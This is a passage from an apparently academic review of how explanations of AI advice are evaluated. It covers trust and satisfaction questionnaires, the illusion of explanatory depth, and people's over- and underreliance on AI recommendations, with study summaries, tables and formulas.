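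Half the participants saw the car crash at the end of the first video, and the other half saw it reach the finish line. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude to the agent but had no significant effect on their trust or on how well they predicted what the car would do.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists found a gap between felt and tested understanding long before anyone looked for it with AI. Rozenblit and Keil named it the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves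 again. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may overestimate their understanding for several reasons. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. People may also assume they understand a system once they can name its main parts. An explanation that lists the features a model uses could encourage this mistake, because it names the parts but leaves out how they interact.

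In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion with SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders on a loan website, where an AI predicted the risk that each borrower would default. In a table of 16 loan requests, red or blue shading showed how far each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The study had 107 online participants and another 40 whom a moderator guided through it by video call. Only the online group first saw the predictions without explanations. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

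| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not measured |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the AI on 8 questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the AI better. When tested, they predicted the AI correctly on an average of 2.7 of the 8 questions, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanation.

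Chromik and colleagues conclude that people fall for the illusion of explanatory depth with AI explanations. The evidence is better in the moderated group, whose ratings fell significantly once they had tried to put their understanding into words, as in the original experiments. Online, ratings hardly changed until people saw how badly they had done, and someone might lower their rating after a poor test result for reasons unrelated to the illusion. The moderated group also spent longer on the tasks, so some online participants may not have tried hard enough to notice what they couldn't explain.

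### From predicting an agent to working with it

If felt understanding is unreliable, evaluators might use prediction tests instead. This assumes that people who can predict an agent know its strengths and weaknesses, and will therefore work better with it. If so, a prediction test can serve as a proxy task for the real work.

The food study by Buçinca and colleagues tested this argument. In it, 183 people did the proxy task of predicting a simulated AI, and another 102 did the real task of making decisions. Both groups saw the same 24 photographs of meals, and the question each time was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right about 75% of the time.

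Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI considered similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which determined its answer. An attentive person could spot mistakes in both. In one list, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and in one set of examples, it had matched churros with chocolate to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

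In the proxy task, participants also saw the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. This is the group that trusted and preferred the example-based AI. They scored 0.64, while someone who always expected the AI to be right would have scored about 0.75 without reading any explanations. On the items where the AI's explanation was wrong, they predicted its answer correctly only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

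The people who did the real task judged the food themselves without seeing its true fat content. Eighteen of them worked alone, 19 saw the AI's advice, and 65 saw the advice with both types of explanation in turn.

| Measure | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: AI's answers predicted | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
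| Real task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Prediction scores didn't indicate that example-based explanations would help people catch more of the AI's errors. In the proxy task, participants trusted and preferred the example-based AI. In the real task, they trusted and preferred the rule-based AI, even though they were more likely to accept its mistakes. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two types of explanation, because most of the AI's advice was right and people did slightly better in those cases with rule-based explanations.

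Some opinions did match performance. People trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made better decisions (74% right against 68%). The six-point gain is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

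The researchers think the two tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to do a prediction task but can skip it when making a decision. A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the example-based explanations, as most people in the proxy task had. But the follow-up doesn't support all of the main result. Many of these participants said errors were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples.

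The argument has another weakness, even if everyone reads every explanation carefully. An agent that gives advice displays its answer, so there is nothing left to predict. The person needs to know whether that answer is right. Being able to predict it helps them judge this only if they already know the right answer, in which case they don't need the advice. Knowing how the agent reaches its answers can still help if it reveals a step the person can check, such as the agent relying on an ingredient that isn't on the plate.

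Prediction is more directly useful when people have to act before the agent does. A driver near an automated car needs to know whether it will change lanes, and a developer needs to know what an agent will do in untested situations. A prediction test comes close to these tasks if it includes enough cases in which the agent fails. People in the food study found those cases hardest to predict.

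## What trust and usability questionnaires measure

Researchers ask users for several opinions about an agent, including how well they feel they understand it, and a user can rate the agent high on one and low on another. For example, a driver can find a navigation system easy to use and its explanations easy to follow, but still not trust its directions.

### Trust as an attitude

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, people form beliefs about an agent from experience and what they hear. Trust develops from those beliefs and leads to an intention to rely on the agent, which people act on if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or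 because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Some researchers instead define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions: people decide what they intend to do by weighing their attitude towards an agent against the risk they perceive. Someone might accept an agent's answer in the pet puzzle but refuse its advice on an insulin dose, even if their opinion of the agent is the same.

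Under either definition, trust requires something to be at stake, but in many experiments very little is at stake. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and automated cars. One chatbot correctly answered simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and viewers rated its risk at 8 out of 100 on average. They also filled in a trust questionnaire about the chatbot, but their responses may have reflected little more than the fact that it answered correctly.

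A high trust rating is good only if the agent merits that trust. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, that drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore ask how well trust matches what the agent can do (calibration) and how much trust changes when the agent's abilities change (resolution). An average trust rating, such as 3.6 on a five-point scale, doesn't measure calibration or resolution.

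The rating also depends on when researchers collect it. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, cite a review that found trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual AI often starts high and falls. A questionnaire at the end of a single session captures only the start of this change.

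### The usual questionnaires

Most questionnaires consist of statements that people rate on a scale, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The items below are paraphrased.

| What people report | Common questionnaire | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust between People and Automation scale | I can depend on the system |
| Satisfaction | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | The explanation is detailed enough |
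| Perceived explainability | System Causability Scale | I could follow the explanations without help |
| Usability | System Usability Scale | The system is more complicated than it needs to be |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | How mentally demanding was the task? |

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for measuring trust in automation in general. It has 12 items, seven about trust and five about distrust, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. Researchers studying people and AI use this scale far more than any other trust questionnaire.

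The satisfaction scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The scale's eight items also cover whether the explanation is complete, useful for the user's goals, informative about the system's accuracy, and helpful for knowing when to trust the system.

Holzinger and colleagues introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* as a quick check of whether an explanation suits its purpose. Its ten items include whether the explanations arrived in time, whether they contradicted one another and whether the person could change the level of detail. As an illustration, one doctor used it to rate a heart-disease risk calculator. Silva and colleagues wrote a longer questionnaire on perceived explainability.

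Usability is different from wanting to use something. *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations* reports ratings of a web tool that predicts the course of tongue cancer. About 91% of respondents agreed that the tool was easy to use, but only 55% said they would like to use it in managing cancer. (The percentages suggest that there were only about 11 respondents.)

Workload is how much effort a task takes, and an explanation can increase it by giving people more to read. NASA-TLX measures workload through people's own reports. Researchers can also measure it without self-reports. For example, one experiment in the survey by Rong and colleagues timed how long people took to memorise an explanation.

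### Reliable scales and valid ones

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. If all items have the same spread of answers, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄),

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.72. Twelve items with the same average correlation give 0.84, so a longer questionnaire looks more reliable even if its items are no more closely related. Researchers generally consider values above 0.8 good.

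Alpha doesn't show what the items measure, and the easiest way to raise it is to ask the same thing repeatedly. The "interpretability" scale in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* is an example, with six items and an alpha of 0.91. Three items state that the person can explain what the results mean, that they can make sense of the results, and that the results make sense to them. The other three are the negatives of those statements. The researchers chose these six from a longer list because they gave the highest alpha. Someone who had confidently misread the results would score high on all six.

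A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, but the evidence for this is often limited. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped an item about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing, and kept the other eight. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.86.

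Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether people rated good explanations higher than bad ones on the scale. Experts wrote good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and the researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse, partly irrelevant and sometimes wrong. Eight volunteers gave the good explanations an average total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. (Eight items rated from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40, so the volunteers apparently used a different version of the scale.) The researchers conclude that the scale is valid, but the bad explanations were easy to recognise, and the test didn't examine whether more satisfied people understood more.

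Scharowski and colleagues tested the trust scale in a much larger experiment. Each participant watched one video of an AI that worked well and one of an AI that failed. The failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, with a similar gap for the cars, so the scale detects large differences in how well an AI works. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

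Even so, the answers didn't fit the original design of the scale, which treats distrust as the opposite of trust and combines all 12 items into one score. A statistical model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted clearly better, though still not well by every criterion. Scharowski and colleagues argue that people can feel both trust and distrust. Someone who has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but invents scientific references has reason to trust it with one task and distrust it with the other. A combined score would put this person in the middle of the scale, next to someone who has never used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to misread or skip negatively worded items, which could also explain the result.

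Researchers also change the wording, which can change what a scale measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the trust questionnaires they use, and few check the modified version. The first satisfaction item in the list that Hoffman and colleagues gave to the 35 researchers was about understanding the explanation, but in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) it is about understanding the system. Someone can understand the explanation "weekly cleaning counted most" and still not know how the agent chose the hamster.

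Researchers sometimes give an existing questionnaire item a new meaning. The tongue cancer study counted the item on ease of use towards "fidelity", which usually means how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. People can't judge faithfulness from how easy a tool is to use, and Wachowiak and colleagues say user perceptions can't establish it at all.

### Two questionnaires from the same person

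Researchers often support the validity of a questionnaire by showing that its scores correlate with those of another. In the video experiment, scores on the trust scale correlated at 0.85 with scores on a questionnaire about trust in the particular situation. Participants filled in both after the same video, and because they only watched, neither questionnaire measured their behavior.

Part of the correlation between two questionnaire scores can come from people's general impression of the agent. If liking for the agent accounts for half the variation in each score, and the other halves are unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.5. Mood and a habit of giving high marks have the same effect. Waiting a day between questionnaires would reduce only the influence of mood.

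Overlapping questions also contribute to the correlation between satisfaction and trust. The satisfaction scale includes an item on knowing when to trust the system, so we would expect it to correlate with a trust scale. In the video experiment, the correlation also pooled ratings of good and bad AI systems. Both scores fell sharply when the AI failed, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if the two scores were unrelated among people who watched the same video.

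Two closely related questionnaires can also have very different relations to behaviour. Call the scores X and Y, and let B be how often people follow the agent's advice. If r is the correlation between two of these, the correlation between X and B can lie anywhere in the range

r(X,Y) × r(Y,B) ± √[(1 − r(X,Y)²)(1 − r(Y,B)²)].

Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.85, as in the video experiment, and Y correlates with behaviour at 0.3. The correlation between X and behaviour could then be anything from −0.25 to 0.76, so researchers have to record behaviour to find out whether a questionnaire predicts it. Rong and colleagues report that when researchers do this, questionnaire scores and behaviour often appear only weakly related, although noisy measurements can also weaken a correlation.

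### The case for and against ratings

Gyevnar and Towers object to the common practice of judging an explanation successful because people rated it highly. If an explanation is meant to help developers find faults in an agent, a high rating shows that they liked it, but not that they found more faults. Ratings may also depend on how researchers phrase the questions and who answers them. Many researchers adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without training in survey design, which Gyevnar and Towers say can introduce bias.

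Testing the wrong people can make task scores misleading, as well as satisfaction ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review arguing that satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts than from lay people, who know less about the subject and the system. But in an experiment that Rong and colleagues describe, explanations improved novices' performance and reduced experts' performance. Gyevnar and Towers accept that task scores also depend on good design.

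One proposed alternative is to measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do. The measure must also show whether people perform better, because an explanation that persuades them to accept an agent's mistakes also changes what they do.

Gyevnar and Towers nevertheless want researchers to collect ratings too, partly because people's opinions affect whether they adopt a system. An agent that improves decisions in an experiment is of little use to people who refuse to work with it, like the operators in the paper mills. Ratings can also help a designer choose between two explanations that lead to equally good decisions, if people find one more tiring or prefer the other. And some research questions are about opinions themselves, such as whether people feel that a system treated them fairly.

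Collecting both questionnaire answers and performance data also shows whether people's confidence in an explanation matches how much it helps them. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people with strong but wrong beliefs about an agent may be worse off than people who saw no explanation. Researchers can detect this only by comparing people's beliefs with their performance.

Few of the earlier studies allowed that comparison. Rong and colleagues list their 97 papers by what each one measured, which gives these counts:

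| Measure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Trust | 31 |
| Felt understanding | 22 |
| Tested understanding | 25 |
| Satisfaction | 10 |
| Workload | 5 |
| Performance of people working with AI | 20 |

A paper can appear in more than one row, and the trust row includes some papers that measured how often people agreed with the AI. Of the 38 papers that measured people's understanding of a model, only nine measured both how well people felt they understood it and how well they did when tested. Some of the trust papers measured trust with a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation", which can't separate trust from distrust or from a general liking for the system.

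*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 more recent studies, most published between 2023 and 2025. All 22 measured objectively whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 also collected subjective ratings. Eight asked about people's confidence in their decisions, five used a trust-in-automation scale and five asked about mental demand. The review included only studies with objective measures, so it shows that researchers who measure behaviour usually ask for opinions as well, but not how many researchers still ask only for opinions.

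## Reliance: accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A person relies on an agent when they accept its advice, whether or not they trust it. Researchers can record reliance without asking for anyone's opinion, but they need to know the right answer in each case to judge whether the person should have accepted the advice.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
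| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

People can also rely on an agent without seeing its output first. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of reliance in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 language-model agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for its team unless the team had muted it. On others, the team saw suggestions from its two agents before giving its own final answer. Some teams muted an agent but could still use its suggestions, which makes sense if the agent knows a lot but answers too hastily. In the other experiments in this section, people see the advice before they decide.

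Reducing overreliance (accepting wrong advice) often increases underreliance (rejecting right advice), and vice versa. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Measuring only overreliance would have made it look like a success. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance, though some of the others measured underreliance in a different way.

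### How reliance turns into accuracy

Let a be the share of the AI's advice that is right, p the share of right advice that a person accepts, and q the share of wrong advice that they accept. If there are only two options, someone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. A person can therefore be right by accepting right advice, which happens in a·p of all decisions, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − q) of them. Adding these gives

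accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q).

This always gives the same result as the earlier formula for a person and an AI together, A + f − m, but it separates the quality of the advice from how people respond to it. Here are some invented cases.

| AI's accuracy (a) | Right advice accepted (p) | Wrong advice accepted (q) | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 |
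| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 |

Suppose people who see only the advice accept 80% of both right and wrong advice, and decide correctly 65% of the time. A persuasive explanation makes them accept 90% of both, which raises their accuracy to 70% although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. With a more informative explanation, they still accept 80% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong advice, which also raises their accuracy to 70%. If an experiment reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

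The persuasive and informative explanations stop being equally good if the AI becomes less accurate, for example because people start using it on unusual cases. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the persuasive explanation lowers people's accuracy from 44% to 42%. With the informative explanation, their accuracy would be 56% if they responded to it as before.

If an explanation raises the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice by the same amount d, their accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d, where a is the AI's accuracy. Their accuracy therefore rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time, which is true of most AI systems that anyone would test. It can rise even when people get worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 25 points more of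 the wrong advice. Their accuracy would still rise by about 1 point.

### Advice on used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern in a real experiment with 240 people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Participants judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model, and was right 75% of the time.

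All participants saw the car's photographs and specifications and the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Half of the participants saw written explanations of the verdicts they were shown.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
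| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column appropriate reliance, because people could only be right by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. It was 5.1 points higher for people who saw everything than for people who saw only the overall verdict. Those who saw everything gained 7.2 points by accepting more right advice and lost 2.1 by accepting more wrong advice. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they accepted was only slightly larger, at 12.8 points compared with 11.6. They made better decisions mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it.

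The explanations themselves raised accuracy by a statistically significant 3 points or so on average. They significantly increased acceptance of right advice, from 70% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60% to 62%, which was not significant. The estimate for wrong advice is much less precise because each participant saw wrong advice on only about four listings. Mishra and colleagues tested directly whether explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently and found no evidence that they did, though a small improvement in judgement remains possible. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, too, explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

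When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. When they conflicted, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no reason to trust the overall verdict. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them whether their decisions were right. In a working system, conflict between the verdicts may well be a sign of error, which would give people good reason to pay attention to it. But two verdicts from the same model can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

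Agreement from an agent also misled the trivia teams. They missed a right suggestion only 3.9% of the time and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one of a team's agents repeated the team's own wrong answer, the rate of underreliance (missing a right suggestion) was 64.5%.

### Whether the advice changed the answer

The car buyers saw the AI's advice before they answered, so "accepting" it includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. A buyer who could tell without help that a price was fair is counted as relying appropriately on the AI, even if they ignored it.

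Raees and Papangelis describe three ways researchers deal with this. Ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, and compare the final decision only with the advice. Another ten take the appropriateness view. They record the person's first answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases in which exactly one of them, the first answer or the advice, was right.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
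|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

The remaining two studies take the dominance view. They also compare people's answers before and after the advice, but they assess whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

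Under the appropriateness view, researchers calculate two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the agent's answer when they were wrong at first and the agent is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the agent is wrong. Suppose someone starts out wrong on 20 pet puzzles where the agent is right and switches on 12 of them. They also start out right on 10 puzzles where the agent is wrong and keep their answer on 7. Their scores are 60% and 70%. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% and 0%, so researchers can detect blind acceptance from the two scores even if the person's accuracy is good.

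Many studies still use cruder measures, most commonly accuracy, which 16 of the 22 used. Eight studies measured how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. Results are hard to compare between studies because definitions vary so much, and the results in the review are mixed. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis list both feature-based and example-based explanations among the interventions without an effect.

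*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares people's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker who faces the same task. People fall short of this benchmark partly because they follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, and partly because they fail to distinguish the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct the first problem, but to reduce the second they need information about the case in front of them.

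### Transparent models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments with a model's help.

The model was a formula that added or subtracted a fixed amount for each feature of an apartment. Some participants saw a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw a version with eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments with nearly the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

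Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues estimated apartment prices, so they could follow the model partway instead of accepting or rejecting its advice outright. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate was from the model's prediction. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. However, on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

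The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, without considering the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was much too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted the problem, but their estimates were closer to the prediction than those of people who didn't see the formula. The apartment had no true price, so the exact errors are unknown. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the prediction, but people who saw the formula gave less accurate estimates. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one.

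A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the original level, gave nearly the same results, so New York's high prices don't explain them.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

W = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

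where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. If someone first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, W is 0.5. Someone who adopts the prediction has a W of 1, and someone who ignores it has a W of 0. The average W was about the same for the two-feature model with its formula visible and the eight-feature model without it.

People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making their own estimates first helped people notice the odd apartments. This complicates the appropriateness view, because recording a first answer can change how people rely on the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review recorded a first answer, so their results may not apply to people who see the advice straight away.

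The fourth experiment returned to the original procedure, but some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Among participants who saw the note, those shown the formula corrected the model about as well as those who weren't. The researchers conclude that the formula's details had distracted people from the apartment itself. This is plausible, although the note might also have worked by making people doubt the model.

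### Stated trust and actual acceptance

In the first apartment experiment, participants also rated how confident they were that each prediction was right. On a five-point scale, they were 0.25 points more confident in the two-feature model with its formula visible than in the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment, so it is weak evidence of a gap between people's confidence in a model and how closely they follow it.

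*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with behaviour more directly. Its 208 participants each checked eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. All participants then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

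Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. That gap of nearly 38 points is larger than the gap of about 12 in the car experiment, perhaps because the evidence was so easy to check. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no group without the documents. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdict or how much they trusted it, but people given an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence.

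After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire on trust. Their scores correlated moderately (0.43) with how often they had used the AI's verdict, so trust was associated with about 18% of the variation in acceptance. This measure of acceptance covers all advice, right or wrong. Because half of the verdicts were wrong, accepting more of them indiscriminately would not improve accuracy. People may also have trusted the AI more because they had just accepted its verdicts. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for these to be consistent with a positive overall correlation, so one or the other is probably a mistake.

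People sometimes rely on an agent for reasons other than trust. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI less than human experts but turned to it more. They complained that it made things up and was bad at mathematics, but one said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". This evidence comes from students' descriptions of their own habits, not from observed behaviour.

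In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a conversational agent that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the agent argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student, and students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the agent always disagreed with the student. At the end, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

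| Agent's record on the first four questions | Would follow its advice (1 to 7) | Accepted its answer on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

The ratings put the three agents in the same order as the students' behaviour, but they don't indicate how often people would accept an agent's answer. Most students accepted the answer of an agent that had been wrong all four times, even though they said they would be unlikely to follow that agent.

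The fifth question was the one each student had felt least sure about among either their right or their wrong answers, so they were easy to persuade. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. The agent's last answer was also right for about half the students, so accepting it was not always a mistake. However, students accepted false answers at least as readily as true ones, and the conversations didn't help overall. Students got 51% of these questions right before talking to the agent and 47% afterwards.

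A later experiment found these conversations considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of the agent's answer. Whether people learned to discount a bad agent depended on feedback. When they weren't told the right answers, they accepted a consistently wrong agent's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right agent's answer 38% of the time.

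## An experiment comparing seven kinds of explanation

Experiments on explained advice usually test only a few kinds of explanation, and they differ in their tasks, participants and agents. When explanations help in one experiment but not in another, it is hard to tell whether the kind of explanation made the difference. Silva, Schrum and colleagues avoided this problem by testing seven kinds on the same puzzles, in an experiment published online in 2022 and in print in 2023. They collected ratings and task results from the same people, so readers can check whether the explanation with the highest ratings also led to the best results.

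### Fourteen puzzles and eight groups

The 286 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and received $5 for about 25 minutes. After passing a quiz on the instructions, they solved five practice puzzles with the agent's advice but no explanations, and rated how explainable the agent seemed. This gave Silva and colleagues a baseline for each person before randomly assigning the participants to eight groups.

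One group saw only the agent's advice, and each of the other seven also saw one kind of explanation. Four of the seven saw counterfactuals, feature importance, decision trees and probability scores, one each. The case-based group saw three earlier puzzles with their answers, the templated-language group saw a sentence naming the most relevant detail, and the crowd-sourced group saw the percentage of experts who chose an answer.

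These explanations differed in content as well as format. For example, the counterfactuals and probability scores gave people a second candidate to consider if they doubted the first.

Every group got the same 14 puzzles in the same order. The agent was right on nine and wrong on five. In one of the five, Carl arrives at work stressed by his commute and wants a drink in the break room that won't stimulate him further. The choices are tea, coffee, whisky and soda. The researchers had written an explanation to fit each wrong answer, so participants could not catch a mistake by looking for a mismatch between the answer and its explanation. After each puzzle, participants saw the right answer and their running score.

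The instructions also said that a different agent gave the advice each time, and the robot's picture and name changed to match. The researchers did this to stop people from adjusting to one agent's record, but it makes the final trust ratings harder to interpret because they cover a series of agents that each answered one question.

Nobody solved the puzzles without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the agent helped at all. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 9 of the 14 right, or 64%. With four possible answers, rejecting wrong advice isn't enough to be right, so the earlier formula for two-way choices needs another term:

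accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q)·c,

where a is the agent's accuracy, p and q are the shares of right and wrong advice that the person accepts, and c is how often they find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Someone who spotted every error but then guessed among the remaining three answers would have a c of 1/3 and get about 10.7 puzzles right.

### Thirty statements about the explanations

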